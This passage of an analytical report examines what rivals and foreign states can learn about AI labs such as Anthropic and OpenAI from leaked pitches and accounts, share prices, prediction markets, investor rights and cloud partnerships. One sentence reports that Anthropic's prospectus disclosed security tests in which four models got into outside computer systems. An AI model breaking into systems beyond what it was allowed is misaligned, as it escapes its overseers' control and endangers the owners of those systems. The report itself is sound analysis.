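| It would raise $5 billion within two years | Amazon and Google alone had promised more than $10 billion by early 2025 |
| It would spend $1 billion over 18 months | It spent about $2.4 billion on compute in 2024 alone |
| It would build a model ten times as powerful | It released Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but "ten times" has no agreed meaning |
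| It would train the model with about 10²⁵ operations | It has not published the number for its models; Meta used almost four times as many for Llama 3 in 2024 |
| Its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy | Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code by September 2026, but other work has changed less |

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used about twice as many operations as the deck's planned training run to train GPT-4, which came out three weeks before the leak. OpenAI had kept its number secret, so readers of the deck couldn't make the comparison, and AIwire thought the planned model would be larger than any in existence.

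They could also have mistaken the $1 billion for the price of one training run. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip when Anthropic wrote the deck, performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilisation:

> 10²⁵ ÷ (3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 40%) = about 8 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 22 million chip-hours

A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish the run in about six and a half weeks, so the plan was consistent with "tens of thousands of GPUs". At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $45 million, less than 5% of the $1 billion. The rest would have to cover experiments, salaries and everything else. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests the $45 million estimate is about right.

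The most quoted sentence in the deck was a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". There is little sign of this so far. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that the leading US labs were still only a few months apart. The prediction also covers later models, so it could still come true.

Some critics complained that the sentence broke a promise they understood Anthropic to have made to its safety-minded supporters, that it would not try to pull ahead of other labs. Defenders replied that Anthropic could be too far ahead for newcomers to catch while staying level with OpenAI. The prediction looks more accurate on this reading, since a newcomer today would have to match contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But an investor would naturally have taken "anyone" to include OpenAI.

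Rivals learned almost nothing about Anthropic's methods from the reports. The deck called the model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" and mentioned constitutional AI, a technique in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles. Anthropic had already published that technique in December 2022.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts and forecasts

Audited accounts are much better evidence than a pitch because an outside firm has checked them. In June 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Zitron, a journalist, wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. OpenAI's research and development expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025.

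The most useful details for a rival were OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, then its main supplier of compute.

| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 | 62% |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 35% |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 0.57 | 3% |

Zitron thinks the first line is mostly the cost of training models. If so, about 62% of the compute OpenAI bought from Microsoft went to research. That is close to Tom's Hardware's later estimate that research and internal use took at least 66% at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The $10.59 billion would rent about 229,000 GPUs for a year at $3,850 per GPU a month, the price in Anthropic's first SpaceX contract. OpenAI probably paid less per chip and got more of them. The second line may include Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's revenue, in which case research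 took more than 62% of the compute.

The losses are harder to interpret. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.35 billion, mainly because of a $41.55 billion accounting charge. OpenAI assigned part of that net loss to other owners and reported the remaining $38.53 billion. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, wrote that the loss would be closer to $8 billion without the one-time charge. That figure is far below the operating loss, which already excludes the charge. A rival that relied on it would have greatly underestimated how much more OpenAI was spending than it earned.

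Forecasts from OpenAI's presentations leaked too. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A few months earlier, Altman had spoken publicly of commitments worth $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two sums cover different periods and probably different things, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half. Even an accurate leaked figure can mislead people who haven't seen the rest of the presentation.

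### Anthropic's draft prospectus

Reuters described Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus on 28 September 2026, four weeks before the public version appeared. Other outlets published their own accounts within a day, including *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). The 2025 figures in the Reuters report match the public version, so the leak was genuine and Reuters reported those figures accurately. But the figures were already nine months old when they leaked, and Anthropic had changed a great deal since.

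| | Draft, as reported in September | Published versions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion in 2025 | $693 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Compute and infrastructure spending | $7.33 billion in 2025 | $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Cash and short-term investments | $20.28 billion in December 2025 | $131.7 billion in June 2026 |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments | at least $518 billion | blank in October, $895.4 billion in November |

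Anthropic raised tens of billions after the September reports and was close to breaking even, with an operating loss of only about 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. A rival with only those reports could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was close to running out of money, because it had promised to spend 25 times as much as it had in the bank.

The news reports also introduced errors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, put the $518 billion of spending in the "coming year". Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a version of the same story, has "coming years", and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives Reuters' period as a decade. In November, Anthropic disclosed that $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, so anyone who believed the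 Korea Times version would have overestimated the company's spending for the next year about sevenfold. Anthropic declined to comment on the leak.

The leak still gave rivals useful information early. IBTimes UK reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the compute. The headline of Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, comes from the draft and presumably refers to a minimum payment that Anthropic owes Google even if it uses less than planned. Rivals could conclude that Anthropic was committed to a large expansion of its compute and would find it expensive to slow down.

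The Indian Express reported that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases as necessary to stay competitive. A competitor could therefore expect Anthropic to keep releasing models at short intervals, but the reports gave no dates.

The draft that Reuters saw had about 80 pages of risks, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, counted 94 in the public version. Anthropic has since had to publish its earlier drafts, so anyone can now compare them to see what it added. In September, only Reuters and the people who already had the draft could do that.

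### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's leaked revenue forecasts for the years after 2025 turned out to be much too low, although investors expect companies to exaggerate their prospects. Its estimate for 2025, made late in that year, was very close. Anthropic expected $4.7 billion, according to The Decoder, and earned nearly $4.6 billion.

Early in 2026 Anthropic projected revenue of up to $18 billion for the year, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*. The quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to $33.2 billion for the first nine months. Some analysts had doubted an earlier target of up to $26 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026*. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had reached $80 billion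 by the end of October.

Anthropic's profit forecast was also too cautious. Fortune reported that investors had seen projections that the company would break even in 2028. It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, but made a loss again in the third. In late 2025, its revenue forecast for 2028 was $70 billion. By August 2026, the forecast had risen to $190–200 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026).

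A rival that halved each of these forecasts to allow for salesmanship would have been even further below the actual figures. But this is only one company in an exceptional year. A lab with disappointing sales would have forecast too high, and its investors would have had less reason to invest again.

### The legal limits of exaggeration

Rule 10b-5 applies to private sales of shares as well as public ones, so a company can't lawfully lie in its pitch. In April 2025 the SEC accused Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand. Federal prosecutors also charged Saniger, alleging that the app's true rate of automation was effectively zero.

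Saniger allegedly lied about what the product already did, which investigators could check, while most of the striking statements in Anthropic's 2023 deck were about the future. A prediction that proves wrong isn't fraud if the company sincerely believed it and had some basis for it, and courts tend to treat vague boasts as sales talk that no sensible investor would rely on. A company can therefore make a claim such as "ten times more powerful" fairly safely, but would take on much more legal risk by lying about how many chips it had or how its latest model performed on a test.

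Section 11, the strict rule for registration statements, doesn't cover private rounds. Private investors who sue generally have to show that they relied on a false statement and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance, but it has to learn about the pitch first, and investors who make money have little reason to complain.

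### How a rival state could misread a pitch

Anthropic wrote the 2023 deck's sentence about 2025 and 2026 to explain why investors should invest immediately, and it would have had the same reason to write it whether its lead was large, small or non-existent. If a foreign intelligence agency had obtained the deck, its analysts might have read the sentence as a secret assessment by some of the best-informed people in the field, and advised their government that it had three years to catch up. Analysts may give a document extra credit simply because it was hard to get.

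Public statements can have the same double purpose. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argued that Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* was also a pitch deck, because a warning that China is catching up makes investing feel patriotic. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, and a warning that is useful to a company can still be true. The danger for governments is that each side may treat the other's fundraising as evidence of a race and speed up in response.

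Leaked pitches are particularly easy to misread because outsiders usually don't see the company records that investors can use to check them. Investors could ask Anthropic for its contracts and test its models, while a foreign analyst had only the claims. The analyst could still have checked the most specific ones. Using the calculation above, they would have found that 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, which many companies and any large state could afford, so the planned model alone could not have given Anthropic a lead that no one else could close.

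Later evidence would have helped more. In July 2024, Meta let anyone download the largest version of Llama 3, which it had trained with almost four times the planned compute. An agency that compared each new pitch with released models, audited accounts and data centres under construction would have noticed that the leading labs were staying close together. It could also have compared several labs' pitches, because if each claimed that nobody would catch up with it, at most one could be right.

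These checks work poorly for a model that a lab hasn't released. A lab could demonstrate a secret system to a few large investors, who would then have good evidence of what it could do. If one of them described the demonstration in a memo that leaked, a foreign government couldn't test the system and would have only the impression of an investor who stood to profit from it.

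## What valuations, share prices and prediction markets reveal

Share prices can contain information that nobody has published. An investor who has seen a lab's secret system may well buy shares without ever writing about it, and if enough informed people buy, the price rises, which anyone can see. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, for example, insiders bought shares months before the company announced that it had found ore. But prices also depend on interest rates, the number of shares for sale and investors' moods, so an outsider has to work out why a price moved.

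### How to measure an unusual price movement

Economists use a method called an event study. They compare a share's return (the percentage change in its price) around some event with the return it would normally have earned. The difference is the abnormal return:

> Abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

Analysts usually estimate the expected return from the share's past behaviour. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market. In a week when the market rises 2%, an analyst would expect the share to rise 3%. If the share rises 10%, the abnormal return is 7 percentage points.

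News can take weeks to spread, so analysts often add up abnormal returns over many days and check whether chance could explain the total. If a share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 2.5%, the total difference over 20 days will typically be 2.5% × √20, or about 11%. By the usual standard, the total would have to reach about 22% before an analyst treated it as more than luck.

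### How Alchian identified the fuel of the hydrogen bomb

The best-known attempt to infer a secret from share prices took place in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. The United States was developing a hydrogen bomb, and RAND's economists wondered what fuel it used. One of them, Armen Alchian, asked his colleague Herman Kahn, and when Kahn refused to tell him, Alchian said he would find out for himself.

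Alchian used a government yearbook to look up which companies produced the candidate metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Then he asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Most had hardly moved, but the price of the Lithium Corporation of America had risen several times over. He wrote a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks" and circulated it inside RAND. Within a day or two, the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

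Alchian was right about lithium. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride. The first American hydrogen bomb had used liquid deuterium, which needed constant refrigeration, but lithium deuteride is solid at room temperature. This made it practical to carry hydrogen bombs by aircraft, so the government was likely to buy a lot of lithium.

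The memorandum is lost, and Alchian's recollections don't match the price records collected in *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014). Alchian remembered the price rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the memorandum in January. The price was $5.125 at the end of December and did not pass $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Either he misremembered the prices or he wrote the memorandum later than he thought.

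The date of Alchian's inference matters because on 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal described lithium as the key to a new, top-secret hydrogen bomb. The inference would have been remarkable before that article appeared, but afterwards he could have learned the answer from it.

### What the later tests show

Newhard repeated the study using daily prices from the Wall Street Journal for 1953 and 1954. He chose four companies, each representing one metal, and left out large firms such as DuPont and Westinghouse because one metal would barely affect their share prices. He compared the four companies' share prices with each other and with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies.

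| Company or index | Metal | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +28% | +461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | +20% | +62% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | +64% |
| Dow Jones index | | +3% | +43% |

The Dow figure for March comes from the index levels that Newhard lists, although he gives the rise as 2.3%. Subtracting the Dow figure from Lithium Corporation's return for the month leaves an abnormal return of about 25 percentage points. The share price peaked on 23 March at 48% above its level before the test. It had already risen 73% in January and February.

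The price rose about 13% in the first week after the test, while newspapers were still reporting that the United States had tested an ordinary atomic bomb. This rise is consistent with insider buying. But the New York Times had also reported that a hydrogen bomb test was coming, which could have led readers of the January article to buy lithium shares.

Lithium Corporation also had good news unrelated to any secret. On 30 November 1953 it reported nine-month profits almost seven times as high as a year earlier, and manufacturers were buying more lithium for grease and ceramics. Newhard did not test whether the returns were larger than chance would produce. His study shows that someone comparing these four shares would have picked lithium, but not that the prices reflected any information the newspapers had not printed.

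*Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) added the missing statistical test and concentrated on late 1953, when Alchian said he did his work. It estimated normal returns from prices between January and July 1953. Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return became statistically significant in mid-November, about two weeks before the profit report and more than two months before the Wall Street Journal article. This supports Alchian, although the buyers may have known about the profits rather than the bomb.

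The result depends heavily on the choice of dates. When Struby ended the baseline period in June instead of July, the weekly result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. When he added prices from the rest of 1954 to the baseline, the returns were generally insignificant until the end of March, after the test.

The story is also famous partly because Alchian was right. Few people would remember his withdrawn memorandum if it had wrongly named beryllium, and even a random guess among the four candidates would have been right a quarter of the time.

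### Share prices and AI model releases

An analyst can study the release of an AI model in the same way. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips if they could train good models cheaply. The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3% that day, so Nvidia's abnormal return was about −14 percentage points, or −11 assuming its shares normally move twice as much as the index.

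The large fall in Nvidia's share price came a month after DeepSeek published the low training cost of R1's underlying model in a technical report in December. A rival who read the report then would have learned of the cost a month before the price fell. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day, which suggests that investors were unsure what the news meant.

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its next model is harder to study. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, but they had been trading for less than two weeks, whereas Struby could estimate normal returns from seven months of earlier prices. An analyst also can't tell from the closing price alone how much of the rise came from the delay and how much from the other possible causes mentioned earlier.

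Large companies are difficult to study because even valuable news may hardly affect their share prices. If a company worth $4 trillion secretly made a discovery worth $40 billion, its share price should rise by only 1%, which could happen on an ordinary day.

### What Anthropic's private valuations measured

Before Anthropic listed, its valuation came from funding rounds, in which investors negotiated a price per share that was then multiplied by the number of shares. These investors had seen confidential accounts, so the price reflected information the public lacked. AllMind collected the valuations and the annualised revenue, or run rate, that Anthropic announced with each one.

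| Round | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |

The valuation rose about two and a half times between February and May, but the revenue run rate more than tripled, so investors were paying about a quarter less for each dollar of revenue. Rising sales were enough to explain the higher valuation, but a rival who looked only at the $965 billion figure might have concluded that investors had learned of a breakthrough.

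The multiple in the last column is a better indicator of investors' beliefs about unreleased technology. If investors had seen an extraordinary secret system, they might have paid more for each dollar of existing revenue. But a higher multiple could instead mean that they expected better profit margins.

Some buyers also had other reasons to invest. Large cloud companies, which sell computing power to Anthropic, supplied $15 billion of the May round under earlier commitments. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of investors' opinion of Anthropic's technology in May than a new decision by an independent fund would be.

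### Interest rates, share supply and enthusiasm

By early October 2026, investors were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic's listing. The November offer price of $83 valued the company at only about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares it may have to issue later, for example to employees. The Tech Portal put the value of the existing shares at $1.1 trillion. The table uses fully diluted valuations.

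| | Price per share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Planned range, 10 November | $70–78 | $1.3–1.4 trillion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2 trillion |
| First day's close | just over $97 | $1.75 trillion |

Moran reports that Anthropic's shares first traded at 34% above the offer price, but they closed only 17% above it, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The company's implied value fell by about $250 billion in a few hours, and investors' beliefs about its models can hardly have changed that much in that time.

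The supply of shares probably explains part of the movement. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, roughly 7% of the total, so the most eager buyers were competing for a small part of the company. Lock-up agreements stopped most existing owners from selling for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to a year. About 3.6 billion shares can be sold earlier, which could push the price down even without bad news about Claude. Index funds that have to buy the shares in December could push it up.

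When interest rates rise, investors value future profits less because they can earn more elsewhere. A profit of $100 billion in ten years is worth about $46 billion today at a rate of 8% a year, but only $39 billion at 10%. A lab whose profits lie mostly in the future could therefore lose a sixth of its value even if nobody changed their view of its technology.

Enthusiasm for AI is harder to measure. Moran reported that worries about capital spending and demand had weakened the rally in AI shares before the listing, which may explain some of the fall from $2 trillion. US share indexes reached seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but OpenAI was planning its own offering, so he had an interest in saying so.

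An event study removes some of these influences by comparing a lab's share-price movements with those of the market or other AI companies. It can't remove influences specific to one company, such as the end of a lock-up, and analysts can still disagree about what the shares are worth. After reading the same prospectus, Morningstar estimated that Anthropic's shares were worth $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

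### Bets on the next model

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 60 cents means traders consider the event about 60% likely. Unlike a share price, the price of a contract on whether OpenAI will release a model by a certain date reflects expectations about a single event.

Polymarket traders predicted Anthropic's listing poorly. In early September, prices implied an 88.5% chance that it would list by the end of October and about a 60% chance that it would be worth at least $2 trillion at the first day's close. It listed on 19 November and was worth well below $2 trillion at the close. Two misses don't show that such prices are generally wrong, but the valuation price reflected the views of fairly few people, who had traded only about $563,000 of contracts.

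Bets by people who already know the answer are more informative. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reported that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

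Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under pseudonyms, so anyone can look for signs of insider trading. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. It looked at each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. These are only suspicions, since a lucky or well-informed outsider could trade in the same way.

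OpenAI fired one employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, and said its policies forbid this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The bets may therefore not have concerned a model release.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on which people would top Google's list of 2025 search trends. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million, according to CoinGeek's *Google worker faces charges over $1.2M in Polymarket trades*. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) reported that Google said he had found the material with a tool available to all employees. He has asked the court to dismiss the charges.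 The case doesn't involve AI models, but a lab that lets all its staff see a release schedule runs the same risk.

In a similar prosecution, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army soldier who took part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is accused of making more than $400,000 by betting on it. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the charges. She held that commodities law covers people who misappropriate confidential information to trade on it, and that secret military information can be property, according to The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

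The judge did not decide whether his contracts were "swaps", the financial contracts this part of the law covers. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explained that the answer depends partly on whether the event could have economic consequences. Prosecutors could probably show this more easily for the release of a commercial AI model than for a military raid.

The trading platforms have also become stricter. According to Pollard (2026), Polymarket rewrote its rules to clarify which trades it forbids, and Kalshi reported a video editor who had traded only about $4,000 on the YouTube star MrBeast's videos. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* noted that both platforms had previously courted people with inside information because their bets made the prices more accurate. If the new rules work, outsiders will learn less from the prices.

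### What a foreign intelligence service could learn

A foreign intelligence service could use prediction markets to get a few days' warning of a model release. This would rarely be of much use, because the lab would soon announce the model anyway. The service might gain more from identifying the person behind a suspicious account, since an employee who has broken the law to trade on a lab's secrets is vulnerable to blackmail.

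Prediction markets are least useful for systems that a lab intends to keep secret. A contract on whether a lab will announce a breakthrough pays nothing if the lab never announces it, so an insider who expects the lab to stay silent has no reason to buy. The prices are also easy to manipulate. One Polymarket contract on the date of Anthropic's listing had only $52,000 of trading, and its price moved ten percentage points in a day. In a market that small, a government could plant a false signal for less than it costs to employ one analyst.

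Suppliers' shares are more promising, because a lab may have to buy things even for a secret project. Alchian's method could work if a lab suddenly needed large amounts of an unusual component from a small listed company, as the US government needed lithium. A service could also rank suppliers by how much they depend on AI labs and check whether the shares of the most dependent had risen the most. If so, that would suggest that investors expected labs to spend more, but it wouldn't show whether they expected this because of a breakthrough or ordinary customer demand.

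False alarms would be a serious problem. If the service tested 200 suppliers every week at the usual 5% significance level, chance would produce about ten false alarms a week, or more than 500 a year. Alchian avoided this problem because he knew there was a bomb and had only a few possible fuels to compare. A service that suspected a particular lab of a particular project could narrow its search in the same way.

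Newhard suggested that careful analysis of foreign stock exchanges might reveal secret government activities. This is plausible, but his example probably makes the method look better than it is. Insiders in 1954 could trade with much less fear of prosecution than they can today, so prices may have reflected more of what they knew. The Soviet Union had also tested its own bomb with lithium deuteride in August 1953, so Moscow could have learned from Alchian's memorandum which fuel the Americans had chosen, but already knew that the fuel worked. For AI, an unexplained rise in a supplier's shares could be a reason to examine its contracts and photograph its customers' data centres, but would be poor evidence of what a lab had built.

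## What private and foreign investors are entitled to know

A private company normally signs a contract promising to send its larger shareholders accounts and budgets. These contracts are confidential, but many US start-ups base theirs on the *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a template from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture capital funds. A lab that raises tens of billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms, so the template shows what investors usually ask for, not necessarily what OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to.

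### The standard contract

Most of the rights belong to "major investors", meaning those with more than a certain number of shares. Each company negotiates the number. NVCA advises setting it high enough to spare the company a lot of paperwork but low enough to include investors who need the information.

| What the company sends | When |
|---|---|
| Accounts for the year, which may have to be audited | Within 180 days of the end of the year |
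| Unaudited accounts for the quarter | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter |
| The number of shares and stock options of each type | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter |
| Unaudited accounts for the month (optional) | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| The budget and business plan for the next year, month by month | As soon as practicable |

The budget is the most revealing item, because it covers the future and no securities rule requires a listed company to publish one. An optional clause in the template also requires the company to explain any material difference between the budget and the year's results. Investors would probably learn from this explanation if a data centre had opened three months late. They might not learn of a postponed training run, because a lab that has reserved chips usually pays for them whether or not the run starts on time.

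Major investors can also visit the company, examine its books and question its executives during working hours, at their own expense. But the company can refuse to show them trade secrets, or anything else that it "reasonably and in good faith considers" confidential. A lab would surely put the test results of an unreleased model in that category. Investors therefore have no contractual right to find out what a lab's best model can do, though a lab that wants their money in the next round may show them the results anyway.

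An optional clause lets a named investor send an observer to board meetings. Observers can't vote, but they receive the same papers as the directors. The company can withhold papers or ask the observer to leave if the meeting would reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information, or if the observer's presence could harm the company competitively. The observer can still tell that the company is protecting something, for example if they have to leave for the same agenda item at three meetings in a row.

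When the company sells new shares, it must tell major investors the number and price, and offer them enough to keep their percentage ownership. They then have 20 days to decide whether to buy. A private lab that used this clause couldn't raise a large sum without its major investors knowing the terms.

Investors must keep what they learn confidential and may use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. But they can show the information to their lawyers and accountants, and to anyone thinking of buying their shares who accepts the same restrictions. A venture fund can also share it with its own partners, which are typically pension funds, universities, wealthy families and sovereign funds. The fund must tell the partners that the information is confidential and direct them to keep it confidential, but the partners sign nothing with the company. One version of the clause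 also lets the fund share the information with prospective partners, and NVCA admits that companies may be uncomfortable with this.

The template is stricter about public bodies, such as state pension funds, which may have to release documents to anyone who makes a freedom of information request. If a venture fund passes its right to buy new shares to such a body, the template's optional wording denies that body a major investor's rights to receive accounts and inspect the company.

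All these information rights end immediately before an IPO, and the company can stop sending accounts 30 to 60 days before it expects to file its registration statement. NVCA explains that a company with public reporting duties can give investors only what it files with the SEC. If Anthropic's contract followed the template, its largest private backers lost their right to see its budgets when it listed in November 2026.

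### Inspection rights under Delaware law

Shareholders can also inspect a company's books and records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law if they have a proper purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies.

Investors who sign the NVCA template waive this right until the IPO. In return, the smaller ones can ask only for the number of shares of each type, at most once a quarter. The major investors' contractual rights also end at the IPO. From then on, a fund with billions of dollars of shares relies on the same statute as a person with one share.

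Delaware weakened that statute with effect from 25 March 2025. Its courts had previously allowed shareholders to see emails, texts and other informal documents, some many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). Shareholders investigating wrongdoing had needed only a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains that the amended law also covers earlier events, but not demands that shareholders had made by 17 February.

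"Books and records" now means a fixed list of formal documents. JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* mentions the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with their decisions, annual accounts for the previous three years, and certain agreements with shareholders. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes two exceptions. If the company doesn't have some of the listed records, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent. A court can also order the company to produce further records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" for them and they are essential to the shareholder's purpose.

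The amendment largely prevents investors in an AI lab from obtaining the most informative records, such as the messages in which researchers discuss a surprising result long before anyone writes a board paper about it. Board papers can still be valuable. If the directors approved a $50 billion compute contract, the document that persuaded them probably explained what the chips were for, and it is on the list of records investors can inspect.

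A shareholder who asks for a company's records has to act in good faith, describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. Suspicion that directors had ignored a danger could be enough, but curiosity about a lab's technology would not. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) concluded from two recent decisions that "proper purpose" is still a low bar. In one of them, from July 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a demand that a lower court had dismissed.

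The owner of one Anthropic share might want to know whether the directors had properly supervised the security tests in which four models got into outside computer systems. The shareholder could cite Anthropic's prospectus, which disclosed those incidents. Anthropic would probably insist on confidentiality and redact unrelated passages, but the shareholder could plausibly get to read board minutes about the incidents. A rival company that bought a share to get the same minutes would have to lie about its purpose.

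### When the investor is also a rival

The NVCA template lets a company deny accounts, inspection and observer seats to competitors, but it defines competitors quite narrowly. The definition covers companies in the same business but excludes a financial firm that owns less than 20% of every competitor and can't appoint a director at any of them. A fund could therefore own 19% of one lab and 5% of another and receive both budgets every year. The fund must not use one lab's budget to help the other, but the same people may read both.

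NVCA notes that most large venture funds expect the company to exempt them by name from its definition of a competitor. It advises caution with "strategic" investors, meaning companies that invest partly to help their own business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are strategic investors that develop their own AI models, so they would count as competitors unless a lab made an exception for them. They need these clauses much less than a fund does, because they also sell the labs computing power, and those contracts can give them more information than shareholders normally get.

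The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, investigated these contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the FTC's staff found in those documents. The staff blacked out many passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain feature, so readers usually can't tell which lab a finding concerns. The companies' evidence stops in September 2024, and they have since changed several of the contracts.

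According to the documents, the partnerships would give the cloud companies direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and the methods for developing and testing them. Early in one partnership, the possible forms of collaboration included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights". At least one partnership allowed employees of each company to work inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

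The cloud companies also learned about the labs' business. One saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial information. Another document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". In at least one case, the lab couldn't release a new model itself until the model was available on its partner's cloud, so the cloud company must have known about each release in advance to prepare for it.

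Little of this depended on owning voting shares or sitting on a board. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said OpenAI would continue to give it information. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". A company with such rights would learn little more from observing board meetings.

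The FTC's staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they treated misuse of this information as a risk to watch, not something they had found. The companies had noticed the risk too, and one described the possibility of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The staff pointed out that a cloud company can see how much its customers use every model it resells, including models from labs in which it has no stake.

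The risk has probably grown since the study, because the partnerships now overlap. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, also supplies Anthropic, and Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, rents computing power to both labs. Each company can compare the needs of two rivals that don't share their plans with each other.

### Evidence that shared investors cause leaks

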